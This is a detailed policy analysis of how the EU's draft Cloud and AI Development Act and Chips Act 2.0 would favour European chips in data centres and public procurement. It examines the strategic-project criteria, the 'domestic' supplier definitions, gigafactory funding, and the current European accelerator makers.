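Even a lawful chip criterion would be hard for a grid operator to apply. Developers ask for a connection years before they order accelerators, so the operator would have to rank projects by the chips they promise to buy. Checking those promises would fall outside the usual work of engineers who manage substations. If a data centre replaced its European accelerators with American ones in its fifth year, the operator could hardly cut off its power, and the projects it had overtaken in the queue would already have been delayed.

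## Does the EU proposal require European chips?

No. Under CADA as the Commission drafted it, every data centre in an acceleration zone would get the faster permits whatever its chips. The strategic-project label in Article 14, where chip origin does count, is optional and open to projects without any European hardware. (Article 32 would also make public bodies consider European added value when they buy cloud services and AI systems, but that governs their purchases and has no bearing on who may build a data centre.)

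Article 14's wording on chips is so loose that the Commission could use it to favour European hardware strongly or hardly at all. Lawyers and journalists have claimed benefits for European chips that the text does not contain.

### Two criteria out of five

The Commission would start by publishing an open call for expressions of interest, which is a public invitation to apply. Developers would send in evidence about their projects, and the Commission could then give the label to those that meet at least two of five criteria. In the European Commission's text, a project meets a criterion if it:

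- runs infrastructure that directly supports essential public functions, such as research, healthcare or public safety (point a)
- has highly sustainable or innovative features (point b)
- helps to keep the electricity grid stable and meets needs that the grid operator has assessed (point c)
- supports the integration of European chips, servers or quantum computers (point d)
- relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in an area the Commission has identified, and contributes significantly to the local economy (point e)

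Six of the ten possible pairs of criteria leave out European chips. A data centre that serves university hospitals and has a large battery that the grid operator needs could qualify under points (a) and (c) using only American accelerators. A data centre full of European chips would still have to meet another criterion. Using European chips therefore affects whether a project qualifies only if it meets exactly one of the other four criteria.

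A developer might still be able to earn the label with a single purchase. Point (b) expressly includes technologies developed under Title II, CADA's research and innovation programme. Under recital 27, that programme should build on the research goals in Chips Act 2.0, the draft EU semiconductor law, including chip technologies for AI and data centres. If the programme produced a working accelerator, a developer who installed it could claim point (b) because the chip is innovative and point (d) because it is European. Nothing in Article 14 rules this out, though the Commission might well object to counting the same chip twice.

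The Commission would have a lot of discretion. It "may" designate qualifying projects but does not have to, and Article 14 sets no date for the first call, no deadline for decisions and no number of projects. The Commission could therefore announce in a call that it would prefer eligible applicants with the most European hardware. European chips would then matter much more than the proposal's text suggests. The Commission probably couldn't make them compulsory, because that would take away the choice that "at least two" gives applicants.

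### What point (d) covers

Point (d) covers projects that help bring European hardware into a data centre's computer systems or its "facility management". The hardware can be any kind of chip, a server or a quantum computer, as long as it was "designed and/or manufactured in the Union". Almost every part of this wording could be disputed.

"Supports the integration of" is weaker than "uses". A company that runs its AI services on European accelerators clearly qualifies, but one that sets aside a rack for a European start-up to test its processor could also claim to support integration. Colocation landlords could therefore apply on the basis that they offer a European chip company cheap space or install cooling that suits its machines.

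The list of hardware also includes servers. If assembly counts as manufacturing, a server put together in an EU factory with eight American accelerators inside would count as manufactured in the Union, even though most of its value came from elsewhere. For an operator that depends on American accelerators, buying such servers could be the easiest way to meet point (d) with its main computers.

"Designed and/or manufactured" refers to where the work happens, and Article 14 sets no condition on who owns the company doing it. Chips designed in Munich by a Californian company would therefore seem to count. Chips Act 2.0 is stricter because, according to Arthur Cox, it supports only semiconductor projects carried out by "domestic undertakings".

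It is also unclear how much of the work has to happen in the EU. A French chip company may license its processor cores from Arm in Britain and lay out the circuits with American software. The manufacturing steps of printing the wafer, packaging and testing often take place in different countries. Article 14 does not specify which of these steps counts, and does not refer to the EU's customs rules on the origin of goods.

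Article 14 sets no minimum share of European hardware, whether by number, value or computing power, and it gives accelerators no more weight than other chips. "Facility management" presumably covers the equipment that runs the building, such as cooling, power distribution and door locks, so a controller in a cooling pump would count as much as an accelerator.

The best argument for a stricter reading is the end of point (d), which describes the project as "thereby strengthening" the EU's semiconductor, quantum and data-centre supply chains and contributing to the aims of CADA and the 2023 Chips Act. The Commission could treat this as a test and refuse applicants whose purchases make no difference to European suppliers. EU courts often interpret laws in light of their purpose, which would support the Commission's reading. An applicant could reply that "thereby" only describes the expected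 result of buying European hardware. Even if the Commission won, a developer would still not know how many European chips were enough.

### Four data centres

The table applies these words to four hypothetical data centres.

| What the data centre contains | Designed in the EU? | Made in the EU? | Does it meet point (d)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American accelerators made in Taiwan | No | No | No, unless servers assembled in the EU count |
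| A processor from an EU company, made in Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes |
| An American accelerator made in an EU foundry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign accelerators, plus EU-made power chips | Possibly the power chips | Only the power chips | Yes, on a literal reading |

A typical data centre today uses American accelerators made in Taiwan. It fails point (d) but loses very little, since it can still earn the label by meeting two other criteria.

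The EU-designed processor keeps the profits and expertise from its design in Europe, and the operator depends on an EU company for software updates and future models. But every wafer comes from Taiwan, so a war or an earthquake there would stop deliveries, as it would for American chips.

The American accelerator made in an EU foundry has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Production is in the EU, but the American designer still controls the software and the next generation of the product, and the US government still has authority over the designer. The foundry might also belong to a foreign company. Both chips would meet point (d) equally well, although one mainly helps European chip designers and the other mainly protects supply. A government that cared about only one of these aims would want a narrower criterion.

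The case is harder to decide if a Taiwanese foundry prints the wafers and only the packaging happens in the EU. If the Commission accepted packaging as manufacturing, an American designer could qualify its existing accelerator by moving that one late step to the EU, without changing the design or the foundry. This would bring some packaging work to the EU, which does little of it for advanced chips, but most people would not call the result a European chip.

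The data centre with EU-made power chips, which convert and regulate the servers' electricity, is the most awkward case for the Commission. Suppose, for illustration, that the foreign accelerators cost €2 billion and the European power chips cost €10 million. The European chips would make up about 0.5% of the combined spending, but the project would still meet the literal wording of point (d).

Such a project would not be unusual. Industrial News' *EU advances chips and AI sovereignty plan* describes Europe as strong in industrial automation and automotive electronics but exposed in AI accelerators. Companies that make electronics for cars and factories also make the kinds of chips that control power and cooling, so many data centres probably contain some European chips already. If the Commission accepted these, nearly every applicant would meet point (d) and would need only one of the other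 four criteria. Point (b) has no threshold either, so an efficient new building with ordinary European power chips might qualify for the label.

If the Commission required European accelerators instead, hardly any project could use point (d) at present. Most applicants would then need to meet two of the other four criteria. The label would be harder to get, but a data centre with only foreign chips could still qualify.

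Politics may explain why the wording is so soft. According to the Belfer Center's policy brief *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), the Commission left an explicit "Buy European" rule out of its sovereignty framework to avoid American retaliation. The brief adds that France favours a European preference while Germany wants a more inclusive approach. The framework covers cloud services rather than data-centre hardware, but the same disagreement would affect any rule on chips. Both governments can more easily accept a criterion that rewards European chips without requiring them and does not define what a European chip is.

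The Belfer Center warns that without a Buy European rule, acceleration zones could entrench the advantage of American hyperscalers, which already have the money to build in them. Point (d) does little to prevent this, because a hyperscaler could ignore the label or meet the criterion with its power supplies.

### What the label brings

Article 14 does not list any benefits. These appear in recitals 42 and 43, which are not binding, and they all concern money.

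Under recital 42, national governments may give strategic projects proportionate support, subject to the EU treaty's rules on State aid. Those rules generally require governments to get the Commission's approval before they subsidise a company. The strategic-project label would not replace that approval, but it might make a government's case easier to argue because the Commission would already have recognised the project's importance.

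In the same recital, the Commission expects strategic projects to address a market failure, meaning that they do something worthwhile that private investors would not fund alone. It also expects public support not to crowd out private finance. A hyperscaler that could easily fund its own data centre would have trouble meeting these expectations, so the label should be worth more to companies that struggle to raise money. But the Commission left both expectations out of Article 14, which doesn't exclude rich or foreign companies.

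In Recital 43, the Commission wants strategic projects to receive support from EU programmes and funds, under each fund's rules and without prejudging the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. It also wants projects that meet the conditions of the planned European Competitiveness Fund to receive a "competitiveness seal", which Arthur Cox describes as a quality guarantee that would reassure institutional investors. The fund is still a proposal, so the seal's value is not yet known.

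Jones Day estimates that tripling the EU's data-centre capacity will take around €200 billion, most of it private, according to the full version of its briefing on Mondaq. Public support could decide whether a few projects go ahead, but it can't pay for most of the expansion. The label may therefore be more useful for attracting private investors. EUDCA, the data-centre association, welcomed the label for this reason, according to Data Centre & Network News' *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. Its members would be applying for the label, so its support is to be expected. There will be no evidence of how investors react until the Commission has labelled some projects.

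Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, fears that a few large companies will crowd out strategically relevant projects because they can mobilise resources that smaller ones can't. It wants the Commission to award the label based on a project's value for European resilience and technological sovereignty, as well as its sustainability. Under the draft, a project can support sovereignty through its chips under point (d), but no criterion covers who owns the data centre.

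Some summaries overstate what the label does. Arthur Cox's table of benefits shows strategic projects getting the fast-track environmental status wherever they are, but Article 13 gives it only to projects in acceleration zones. The mistake probably arose because the label and the status share a name. The firm's 18-month permit deadline for labelled projects outside zones may also come from what sounds like a policy goal, rather than from the Net-Zero Industry Act. Elsewhere in the same briefing, Arthur Cox writes that operators should be able to get their permits in under 18 months by 2030.

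### How a project would lose the label

The label would last for the project's predicted lifetime, which the applicant must estimate and justify. For a data centre this could be 20 years or more, during which the operator might replace its accelerators four or five times. A project could therefore earn the label with one generation of chips and keep it after replacing them.

Under the proposal, the Commission "may" withdraw the label, but doesn't have to, if the project no longer meets "the relevant criteria" or if the application contained incorrect information that affected the result.

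Suppose a data centre earns the label in 2029 by serving hospitals and installing European accelerators. In 2034 the operator replaces them with faster American ones. The project now meets only the criterion of serving hospitals, so the Commission could withdraw the label. But if the building's power supplies contain European chips, the operator could argue that the project still meets point (d) and that nothing relevant has changed.

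It is also unclear how the Commission would find out. CADA would require cloud companies to report material changes that affect their Union assurance level, but Article 14 contains no such duty for strategic projects and does not provide for inspections or regular checks of the hardware. The Commission would have to rely on complaints or funding conditions, or include a reporting duty in the call.

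A project whose status was withdrawn would lose "all rights connected to that status under this Regulation". This penalty would have little effect, since the articles on data centres attach no specific rights to the status. Whether the company had to repay a subsidy would depend on the subsidy's terms, so a government that paid extra for European chips would be wise to include a repayment clause.

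### The missing grid privileges

The most valuable benefit that lawyers and journalists have reported is help with electricity. The clearest example comes from Jones Day, which wrote in June 2026 that a data centre could earn priority connections and lower network fees by using chips made in Europe or by shrinking its energy footprint. The firm did not cite an article of the proposal. In countries with long connection queues, such a privilege could be worth far more to a developer than a funding seal.

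CADA contains no such privilege in its articles on data centres (10 to 15) or in the recitals that explain them.

The claim predates the proposal. On 1 June, two days before the Commission published CADA, Reuters' *EU cloud rules to curb Big Tech's access to strategic tenders* reported that, under draft documents seen by its reporters, data centres that used European-made chips or cut their energy costs would get preferential access to the grid and pay lower network charges. Reuters warned that the plans could still change.

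Most likely, the Commission dropped the privilege at the last moment and some later summaries kept it. Jones Day's version has the same two benefits as Reuters's and the same two ways to earn them. Both mention only chips made in Europe, whereas the published text also accepts chips designed there. But this evidence is circumstantial. Reuters paraphrased the draft without quoting the passage, so it may have combined several provisions into one sentence, and Jones Day may have had another source.

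Other documents don't contain the missing provision either. The Commission's memorandum introducing CADA describes strategic projects as innovative, sustainable or helpful in spreading computing capacity across the EU, and does not mention European chips. Recital 38 refers to a future proposal on electricity bills that would reward "system-friendly consumption", which is unrelated to who made the chips. The Commission's draft law on network charges followed on 17 July, too late to be the source of a claim made in June. BTW Media points out that even this draft would not give data centres an automatic discount or a fast-tracked connection. Amendments can't be the source either, because Parliament's negotiators did not present their draft report until November.

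Industrial News makes a looser claim, that the package proposes "preferential treatment" for facilities that use European-made chips and improve their energy efficiency. This is easier to defend, because a project with both features could well meet points (b) and (d), and the label is a form of preferential treatment. But readers could still think the treatment was automatic, when the project would have to apply and the Commission would have to choose it.

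Jones Day also advises companies to consider the advantages of European-manufactured chips "for priority permitting" when they choose and design their sites. A developer who followed this advice could pay more for accelerators, or accept slower ones, and still get the same permitting deadline and the same place in the grid queue as a project using chips from Taiwan.

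## Which other EU rules push buyers towards European chips?

Several other EU rules would push buyers towards European chips, but most of them apply to public buyers. A city council choosing a cloud service would have to give some credit for European hardware, whereas a company building a data centre could ignore the chip criterion in Article 14. The rules come from CADA, Chips Act 2.0, a funding competition for very large AI data centres and the planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. CADA and Chips Act 2.0 each have an Article 32, and the two articles do very different things.

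| Rule | Whom it binds, and when | Does it reach private data centres? | Strength beside Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADA, Article 32 | Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems | Only when operators bid for public contracts | Compulsory, but worth few points |
| Chips Act 2.0, Articles 30 and 31 | Public buyers in critical sectors, at first by choice | Rarely | Weaker, since it mainly produces information |
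| Chips Act 2.0, Article 32 | Companies in a sector the Commission calls "risk-prone" | Yes | Potentially much stronger, but not tied to European chips |
| Chips Act 2.0, Article 42 | Certain chipmakers, in a declared crisis | Only as possible customers | Compulsory, but directs supply, not purchases |
| AI gigafactory call | Consortia that win funding | Yes, if they bid | Much more money, with no reported chip condition |
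| Cybersecurity Act revision | Buyers in the areas it covers | Depends on the final scope | Stronger, but only excludes suppliers |

### Points for European hardware

Article 32 of CADA would change how public bodies score bids for innovative cloud services and AI systems. When judging quality, they would have to assess how far each bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. The European Commission lists four things for them to look at:

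- the bidder's contribution to the EU's digital supply chain, including its use of software or hardware designed or manufactured in the EU
- its use of technology developed in the EU, such as the results of EU-funded research
- what the innovation adds to security of supply
- how much of the service runs on "critical computing, storage and networking hardware components" designed or made in the EU

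Article 32 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) uses "shall", so it would require public bodies to consider added value for the EU market. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) understates this by describing them as "encouraged" to do so. The duty would apply whatever the value of the contract, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a summary by the law firm Eubelius.

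The reward is small, though. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that added value would account for 15 of 120 points. Article 32 itself contains no number and requires only that the criteria be "ancillary and not decisive". If a buyer split the 15 points evenly among the four elements, the computing hardware element would be worth 3.75 points, about 3% of the total.

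The phrase "not decisive" is unclear when applied to criteria that earn points. Suppose one bidder scores 90 of the other 105 points and none of the 15 for European added value, while a rival scores 80 and gets all 15. The rival wins by 95 to 90 because of the European points. If "not decisive" ruled this out, the points could never change a result and there would be no reason to award them. Buyers will probably read the phrase as a limit on how much weight they give the criteria, but a losing bidder could dispute that reading in court.

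The hardware element is better drafted than Article 14's chip criterion. It covers only computing, storage and networking components, so a chip in a cooling pump wouldn't count. It also depends on how much of the service uses European components, so a buyer can give more points for more European hardware. But bidders who can't feasibly use European components can still score with foreign ones that strengthen security of supply and the European ecosystem. A cloud company might claim that buying accelerators from a second American designer does this, because it reduces dependence on Nvidia.

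These rules would affect a private operator only when it competed for public contracts. An operator with mostly commercial customers is unlikely to re-equip a whole data centre to gain a few points in a tender, but it might set aside some European machines for its public customers. Article 37 would let the Commission buy data-centre services on behalf of several governments, which might make this worthwhile. The articles on joint purchasing contain no chip criterion of their own.

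CADA would also allow the Commission to eventually require private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to assess their cloud services and reduce the risks. Those assessments are modelled on the ones that public bodies would carry out to choose a Union assurance level. They cover foreign access to data and interruptions of service, so they would give these companies little reason to ask whose chips their provider uses.

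### A declaration about where the chips come from

Article 30 of the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would let public buyers in critical sectors ask bidders for a "security of supply declaration" when buying equipment that contains chips, starting one year after the law takes effect. A hospital buying servers could find out which companies supplied the chips, what proportion of those companies were "domestic", and whether the bidder had a second source if one supplier failed. The bidder would also describe what its offer adds to the EU's chip supply chain.

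A buyer that asked for the declaration could then set requirements for the chips, such as award criteria or contract clauses. As in CADA, these would have to be ancillary and non-decisive. The Commission also lists technical specifications and selection criteria among the tools, but these are hard to reconcile with that limit because a bidder that fails one is normally eliminated.

Under Article 30, a public buyer "may" ask for the declaration but doesn't have to reward any bidder for its contents. This is weaker than the account in Agence Europe's *EU wants to secure its place in global market*, which reports that the law will create preferential access for "Made in Europe" chips in public procurement.

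The Commission could make the declaration compulsory under Article 31. If its monitoring found a risk to chip supplies, it could recommend that public buyers look to domestic companies. If the risk persisted, it could then decide for which equipment buyers must demand a declaration. Buyers would have to obtain the declaration, but the article does not oblige them to choose the bid with the most domestic chips.

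Even this duty has exceptions. A buyer could disregard it if only one supplier could do the job, if a similar recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cause technical incompatibility or disproportionate cost. Buyers may presume that a cost difference is disproportionate if it exceeds 25% of the tender's value, or €2.5 million on a €10 million purchase of AI servers. Accelerators account for much of an AI server's price, so an expensive European accelerator could easily exceed the limit, but a European power chip almost never would.

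Article 30 would mostly not apply to private data centres, because it concerns chips built into the infrastructure, equipment or systems that a public contract covers. It clearly applies to a hospital that buys servers, but it is a poor fit for one that rents computing power and so never acquires the chips. The article's main effect may be that governments learn where their critical equipment comes from, which they often don't know now.

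### "Domestic" can mean American

The preference for domestic companies also covers some from outside the EU. Article 2 also counts companies as domestic if they are owned and controlled from countries that have a free-trade agreement, a customs union or a semiconductor partnership with the EU, or that have signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. The Commission's reason is that the EU has promised these countries access to its public contracts.

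The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all parties to that agreement, so Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix would apparently qualify as domestic. China is not a party, so in practice the definition would exclude Chinese-owned suppliers but include most others that matter to a data centre.

Chips Act 2.0 would also classify chips differently from CADA. An Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan comes from a domestic company under Chips Act 2.0 but fails CADA's test of being designed or made in the EU. A power component from the Hamburg factory of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker under Chinese ownership, passes CADA's test because it is made in the EU, but Nexperia presumably would not count as domestic under Chips Act 2.0 because of its owner's nationality. The Commission had Nexperia in mind, since the company's exports stopped for a time in late 2025 and some European manufacturers had to suspend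 production.

The definition also loosens the rule that only domestic undertakings can run the chip projects that Chips Act 2.0 supports. An American-owned company established in the EU could pass that test, although other tests also apply.

A supplier might lose its domestic status. In recital 73, the Commission wants the definition to reflect any trade concessions that the EU withdraws in a dispute. If the EU suspended American companies' access to public contracts, for example, they might no longer count as domestic.

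The parts of Chips Act 2.0 that do favour chips designed or made in the EU are much softer. Article 8 would require the Commission and national governments to "stimulate the uptake" of such chips in key markets, including cloud, by bringing chipmakers and customers together to discuss specifications and design products jointly. A separate forum would showcase European technology. No buyer would have to order anything. Global Trade Alert's *Commission proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen capacity in advanced semiconductor technologies* nevertheless classes the whole proposal, like CADA, as a "local content incentive", a label that fits Article 8 better than the purchasing rules.

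### If data centres became a "risk-prone" sector

Article 32 of Chips Act 2.0 is the provision that could affect private data centres most. It would work in stages:

1. The Commission finds evidence of supply risks, consults the European Semiconductor Board, on which national governments sit, and designates a sector as risk-prone.
2. It can then publish guidance on assessing the risks and recommend remedies, including dual sourcing, which means buying from two suppliers, at least one of them domestic.
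3. If it concludes that the sector hasn't adequately followed the recommendations, it can adopt a binding act. This could cover risk assessments, chip purchasing, dual sourcing, stockpiles and diversification.

Data centres are eligible for designation because the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) include "Datacentres, cloud and AI" in the list of industries from which the Commission can choose. Recital 79 also lists data centres, carmaking and industrial automation as sectors where chips make up a large share of the product's value. That makes designation more likely, but the Commission would still need evidence of a risk. The law is some way off, since BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* tracker page showed it at first reading in November 2026.

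Companies in a designated sector could not opt out of a binding act the way developers can opt out of Article 14, by not applying for a label and giving up its benefits. Yet the act would not necessarily lead companies to buy more European chips. An operator that bought accelerators from both Nvidia and AMD would satisfy the recommended form of dual sourcing without buying anything designed or made in the EU, because both suppliers count as domestic under Article 2.

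The Commission might try to go further. The list of possible measures includes "procurement of semiconductors" with no further limits, so in theory a binding act could require a share of chips to come from EU factories. But Recital 81 calls for targeted and proportionate measures, and compulsory purchases of European accelerators would be hard to defend when so few exist. A requirement for power chips would be easier to defend because European companies make them in quantity. Stockpiling also makes more sense for power chips. Accelerators lose much of their value in storage as newer models appear, and if every operator built up a reserve during a shortage, the shortage would get worse.

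Article 32 also does not specify who would have to comply. "Sectors or subsectors" would have to take the binding measures, but companies buy the chips. For a colocation site, the Commission would have to say whether the landlord or the tenants have the duty.

### Conditions on chipmakers

Other parts of Chips Act 2.0 apply to the companies that make chips. Its "strategic projects" are semiconductor projects, separate from CADA's label for data centres. To qualify, a project must bring "significant added value to the Union", reduce its supply chain's dependence on non-domestic companies and involve more than one EU country in some way. Agence Europe describes the added-value requirement as a condition for EU subsidies and national aid.

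A data-centre operator would have no duties under these rules, but might eventually have more European hardware to buy. One of the planned projects would design and prototype AI chips and complete racks of AI servers, then test them on a shared EU testbed. The Commission also plans a research programme on processors and accelerators "designed and, where appropriate, manufactured in the EU". The programme may use innovation procurement, in which public bodies order early versions of a product that the market doesn't yet offer, giving the supplier a first customer.

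Recognised chip projects also accept obligations in a crisis. The crisis stage requires a shortage so serious that critical sectors can't get, repair or maintain essential products. The Commission would propose it, and the Council would have to approve it by qualified majority, for up to 12 months at a time. The Commission could then impose "priority-rated orders", which a chipmaker must fulfil before its other contracts, at a fair price. It could impose them on recognised projects, on companies that accepted this possibility when they took public money, and on chipmakers in the EU that receive a similar order from a foreign government.

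Data centres might benefit, because digital infrastructure is on the list of critical sectors. But a customer could receive priority only if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce its risks and still couldn't avoid the shortage. An operator that had ignored advice on dual sourcing might therefore be ineligible. This gives companies a reason to follow the Commission's guidance before it becomes binding.

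Priority orders would do little for AI computing in the near future. The Commission acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, which include AI chips. The Commission can't order a factory in Taiwan to serve European customers first, and a European factory can refuse an order that it isn't technically able to fill.

### Seven AI gigafactories

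Public money for the data centres themselves could push buyers more strongly. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a competition to build seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Four smaller sites will have 25,000 to 75,000 specialised AI chips each, and three larger ones will have 40,000 to 100,000 each (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*). Together they would need 220,000 to 600,000 chips.

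Each smaller project could receive up to €1 billion in public funding and each larger one up to €2 billion, for a combined maximum of €10 billion, a third of the headline total. Companies that want the money have to accept the terms, so a chip-origin condition on this funding would apply directly to private operators. It would also be a much stronger incentive than Article 14, which attaches no fixed sum to its label.

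Haeck's report mentions no condition on where the chips come from. A strict origin condition would be nearly impossible to meet at first. The Commission plans to choose the winners by early 2027 and give them 18 months to build, so the sites should be finished around the second half of 2028. The Commission's planned European factory for leading-edge chips, including AI chips, might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. European-designed accelerators made abroad could arrive sooner, but a consortium that relied on them for tens of thousands of chips would run a big risk of missing its deadline.

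A condition on replacement chips would be more realistic. Operators that install their first accelerators in 2028 will probably replace many of them in the early 2030s, when a European factory may be starting up. A funding agreement could require operators to invite European suppliers to bid for the replacements, or to test European chips beforehand. This would give European chip designers a potential large customer without delaying construction.

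### Excluding suppliers

An origin rule can also list suppliers that buyers must avoid. The main EU measure of this kind is the planned revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would create a power to exclude suppliers that the authorities consider high-risk. In recital 74 of Chips Act 2.0, the Commission leaves cybersecurity risks from particular suppliers to cybersecurity law instead of including them in the supply declaration.

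The Commission plans a related assessment of the chips that public bodies buy for certain critical sectors. It would examine technical vulnerabilities and "non-technical factors", which presumably include a foreign government's influence over the supplier. Whether a private data centre would ever have to give up a supplier's equipment depends on which sectors and components the revised Cybersecurity Act ends up covering.

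An exclusion bars the buyers it covers from using certain suppliers, so for them it is much stronger than Article 14. It can also work before Europe has its own alternative, as long as someone outside the excluded group makes the part. But it may do little for European accelerators, because the most likely targets are Chinese companies, and an operator that could not use Chinese accelerators would most probably buy American ones.

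European manufacturers have more to gain in power electronics and other ordinary components, where they compete with Chinese suppliers. Even there, removing a supplier can work against the aims of Chips Act 2.0. If an operator buys the same part from one Chinese and one German company and has to drop the Chinese one, it is left with a single source until it finds another.

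## Could a developer meet a chip-origin condition, and would it pay?

A developer could already meet a condition that accepts any European chip, at almost no cost, because European companies make the kind of power chips every data centre needs. European accelerators are much harder to get. By early December 2026, one company was shipping a small accelerator and another was preparing to mass-produce a large one, and both relied on foreign companies' factories to make them. A developer that filled a fifth of its site with slower European accelerators could lose several hundred million euros of income over five years, so it would want a large benefit in return.

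### The chips on offer

American companies supplied 96% of the AI chips sold in the EU in 2024, according to the European Commission's impact assessment for Chips Act 2.0. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026) puts European data centres' dependence on non-EU AI technology at about 100%. Ceccarelli works for the Commission and was presenting a programme to reduce that dependence, but the 96% market share suggests he did not exaggerate by much.

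Axelera, founded in Eindhoven in 2021, has the most customers. Its first chip, Metis, went into factory machines, security cameras and robots. In September 2026 it began shipping products based on a larger chip, Europa, which works in selected Dell and Supermicro servers, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (2026). Samsung manufactures Europa, according to a wire report by Sterling. Axelera reports more than 600 customers and contracts worth tens of millions of dollars to supply AI factories, the EU's publicly funded AI computing centres. Titania, its data-centre chip for large language models, should ship in 2027.

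VSORA, a French company, has designed a much bigger accelerator, Jotunn8, which TSMC makes in Taiwan on a 5-nanometre process. GUC (2026), a Taiwanese firm that turns other companies' circuit designs into manufacturable chips, announced in May that it had handled everything from the list of circuit connections to production. So some of the engineering probably also took place outside the EU. VSORA's staff said in March that mass production would happen in 2026, but the module on their trade-fair stand held a dummy package with no real chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *VSORA Jotunn8 auf dem Cloudfest*.

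SiPearl, also French, has designed a central processor (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server and feeds data to its accelerators. Its first product, Rhea1, uses 80 cores licensed from Arm, and TSMC makes it. The launch slipped from 2023, and the company received its first samples in May 2026. It planned to put the chip on general sale at the end of the year. Even then it will be a limited run for selected customers, because the type of memory it uses is hard to get, according to *SiPearl's long-awaited Rhea CPU finally gets in the lab* (Tom's Hardware). Peddie (2026) reported in *Europe builds its own AI server* that both SiPearl and Axelera were shipping by 4 December.

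All three companies would pass CADA's test, which accepts a chip designed in the EU wherever it is made, but none would pass a test that required manufacture in the EU.

### Speed, software and volume

Europa and Jotunn8 are both accelerators, but Europa was designed for very different work, and a developer could not sensibly use it to replace large accelerators. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip running a language model has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 32 gigabytes. Europa can read about 200 gigabytes a second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Axelera AI Europa*, so it could give one user at most about six tokens a second, which is close to reading speed. Jotunn8 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit would be about 250 tokens a second. Europa does use less power, with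 a single-chip card drawing 45 watts against Jotunn8's 500.

Jotunn8's specifications look competitive. Its 288 gigabytes of memory matched what AMD and Nvidia were offering in March. VSORA also claims three times the performance of Nvidia's B200 accelerator when running Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model from 2023. The company ran that comparison itself, using a standard industry benchmark, and planned to enter a later public round. Any lead may not last, because Hardwareluxx expected Nvidia's next systems, called Vera Rubin, to be extremely fast at this kind of work.

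Software may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Programmers write AI models in general frameworks, and a chip company has to supply the tools that translate those models into instructions for its hardware. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades on its tools, and many programs use them directly. Axelera supplies its own kit for converting models. Hardwareluxx doubts whether VSORA can keep up on software, and warns that being European won't matter much if no partner wants to use the hardware. A cloud company's customers choose which accelerators to rent, and they may not want one that requires them to adapt and retest their programs.

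Axelera and VSORA both sell accelerators for running finished models, not for training them. A data centre that trains models could install these chips, but only in a separate section for other customers.

Volume is the hardest gap to close. The Commission's programme, which Ceccarelli was presenting, shows that the market is still at an early stage. It first gives up to ten companies that already have working silicon up to €1 million each to build a demonstrator. A neutral platform then tests all the chips on the same workloads, and the best earn a label that lets them compete for about €60 million to develop complete racks. A group of AI factories and European cloud companies would then spend around €60 million on pilot systems, after setting aside up to €10 million for testing and administration.

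The whole process should take about 42 months, from early 2027 to mid-2030. At €80,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server and network, €60 million would buy 750. National governments might double the money, but a single 100-megawatt AI data centre could hold about 40,000 accelerators.

SiPearl has a similar problem. Its first customer, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, will install more than 2,600 Rhea1 processors in the Jupiter supercomputer, according to Bits&Chips' *Europe’s first homegrown server CPU powers on after five-year delay*. SiPearl's reference server for AI pairs one CPU with two accelerators. At that ratio, 40,000 accelerators would need 20,000 CPUs, nearly eight times the Jülich order.

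Money limits how fast any of these companies can grow. Axelera has raised more than $450 million and is in talks for about $400 million more. The EU's new €525 million chip design platform offers start-ups grants of up to €16 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU launches €525M platform to back European chip design start-ups*). That could help a company finish a design, but Axelera's experience suggests that getting a data-centre chip to market costs many times that amount. The start-ups also face competition from revived incumbents (Harold, 2026, *Europe's AI chip moment*).

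### What EU factories can make

Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation in nanometres. The number no longer corresponds to a physical dimension, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation. The Commission counts processes of 7 nanometres or below as advanced, and accelerators generally need these.

The EU has one factory at that level, Intel's in Leixlip, Ireland, which can process about 35,000 wafers a month on Intel's 3-nanometre-class technology. Intel uses that line for its own products, so VSORA could not place an order there. TSMC and its partners are building a foundry in Dresden that will take outside customers, but it will start at 28 and 22 nanometres and later move to 16 and 12. Those processes suit chips for cars and factory equipment, but the foundry could not make Jotunn8 with them.

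If Intel makes server processors at Leixlip, an ordinary American CPU would count as manufactured in the Union. A developer could then meet a loosely worded chip condition under CADA by choosing Intel for some of its servers.

The EU's weakness in advanced chips is part of a broader shortfall in chip production. The 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise the EU's share of world production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* cites a 2024 official forecast of 11.7%. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the act's targets and monitoring lacked clarity and called for an "urgent reality check". Van Gerven (2026), in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*, calls the 20% goal "far too ambitious".

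The EU's chip-making capacity should grow, but only about as fast as the world's. The Commission's impact assessment uses estimates by the research firm IDC, which puts the EU at 8.1% of the world's wafer-processing capacity in 2023 and expects the same share in 2030. (This is lower than 11.7%, probably because it counts wafers, while the target concerned revenue.) If companies carry out every planned investment, EU capacity should grow from 1.07 million wafers a month to about 1.48 million over that period. These figures imply that world capacity will rise from roughly 13 million wafers a month to 18 million. A 20% share in 2030 would be about 3.7 million, two and a half times the EU's expected capacity.

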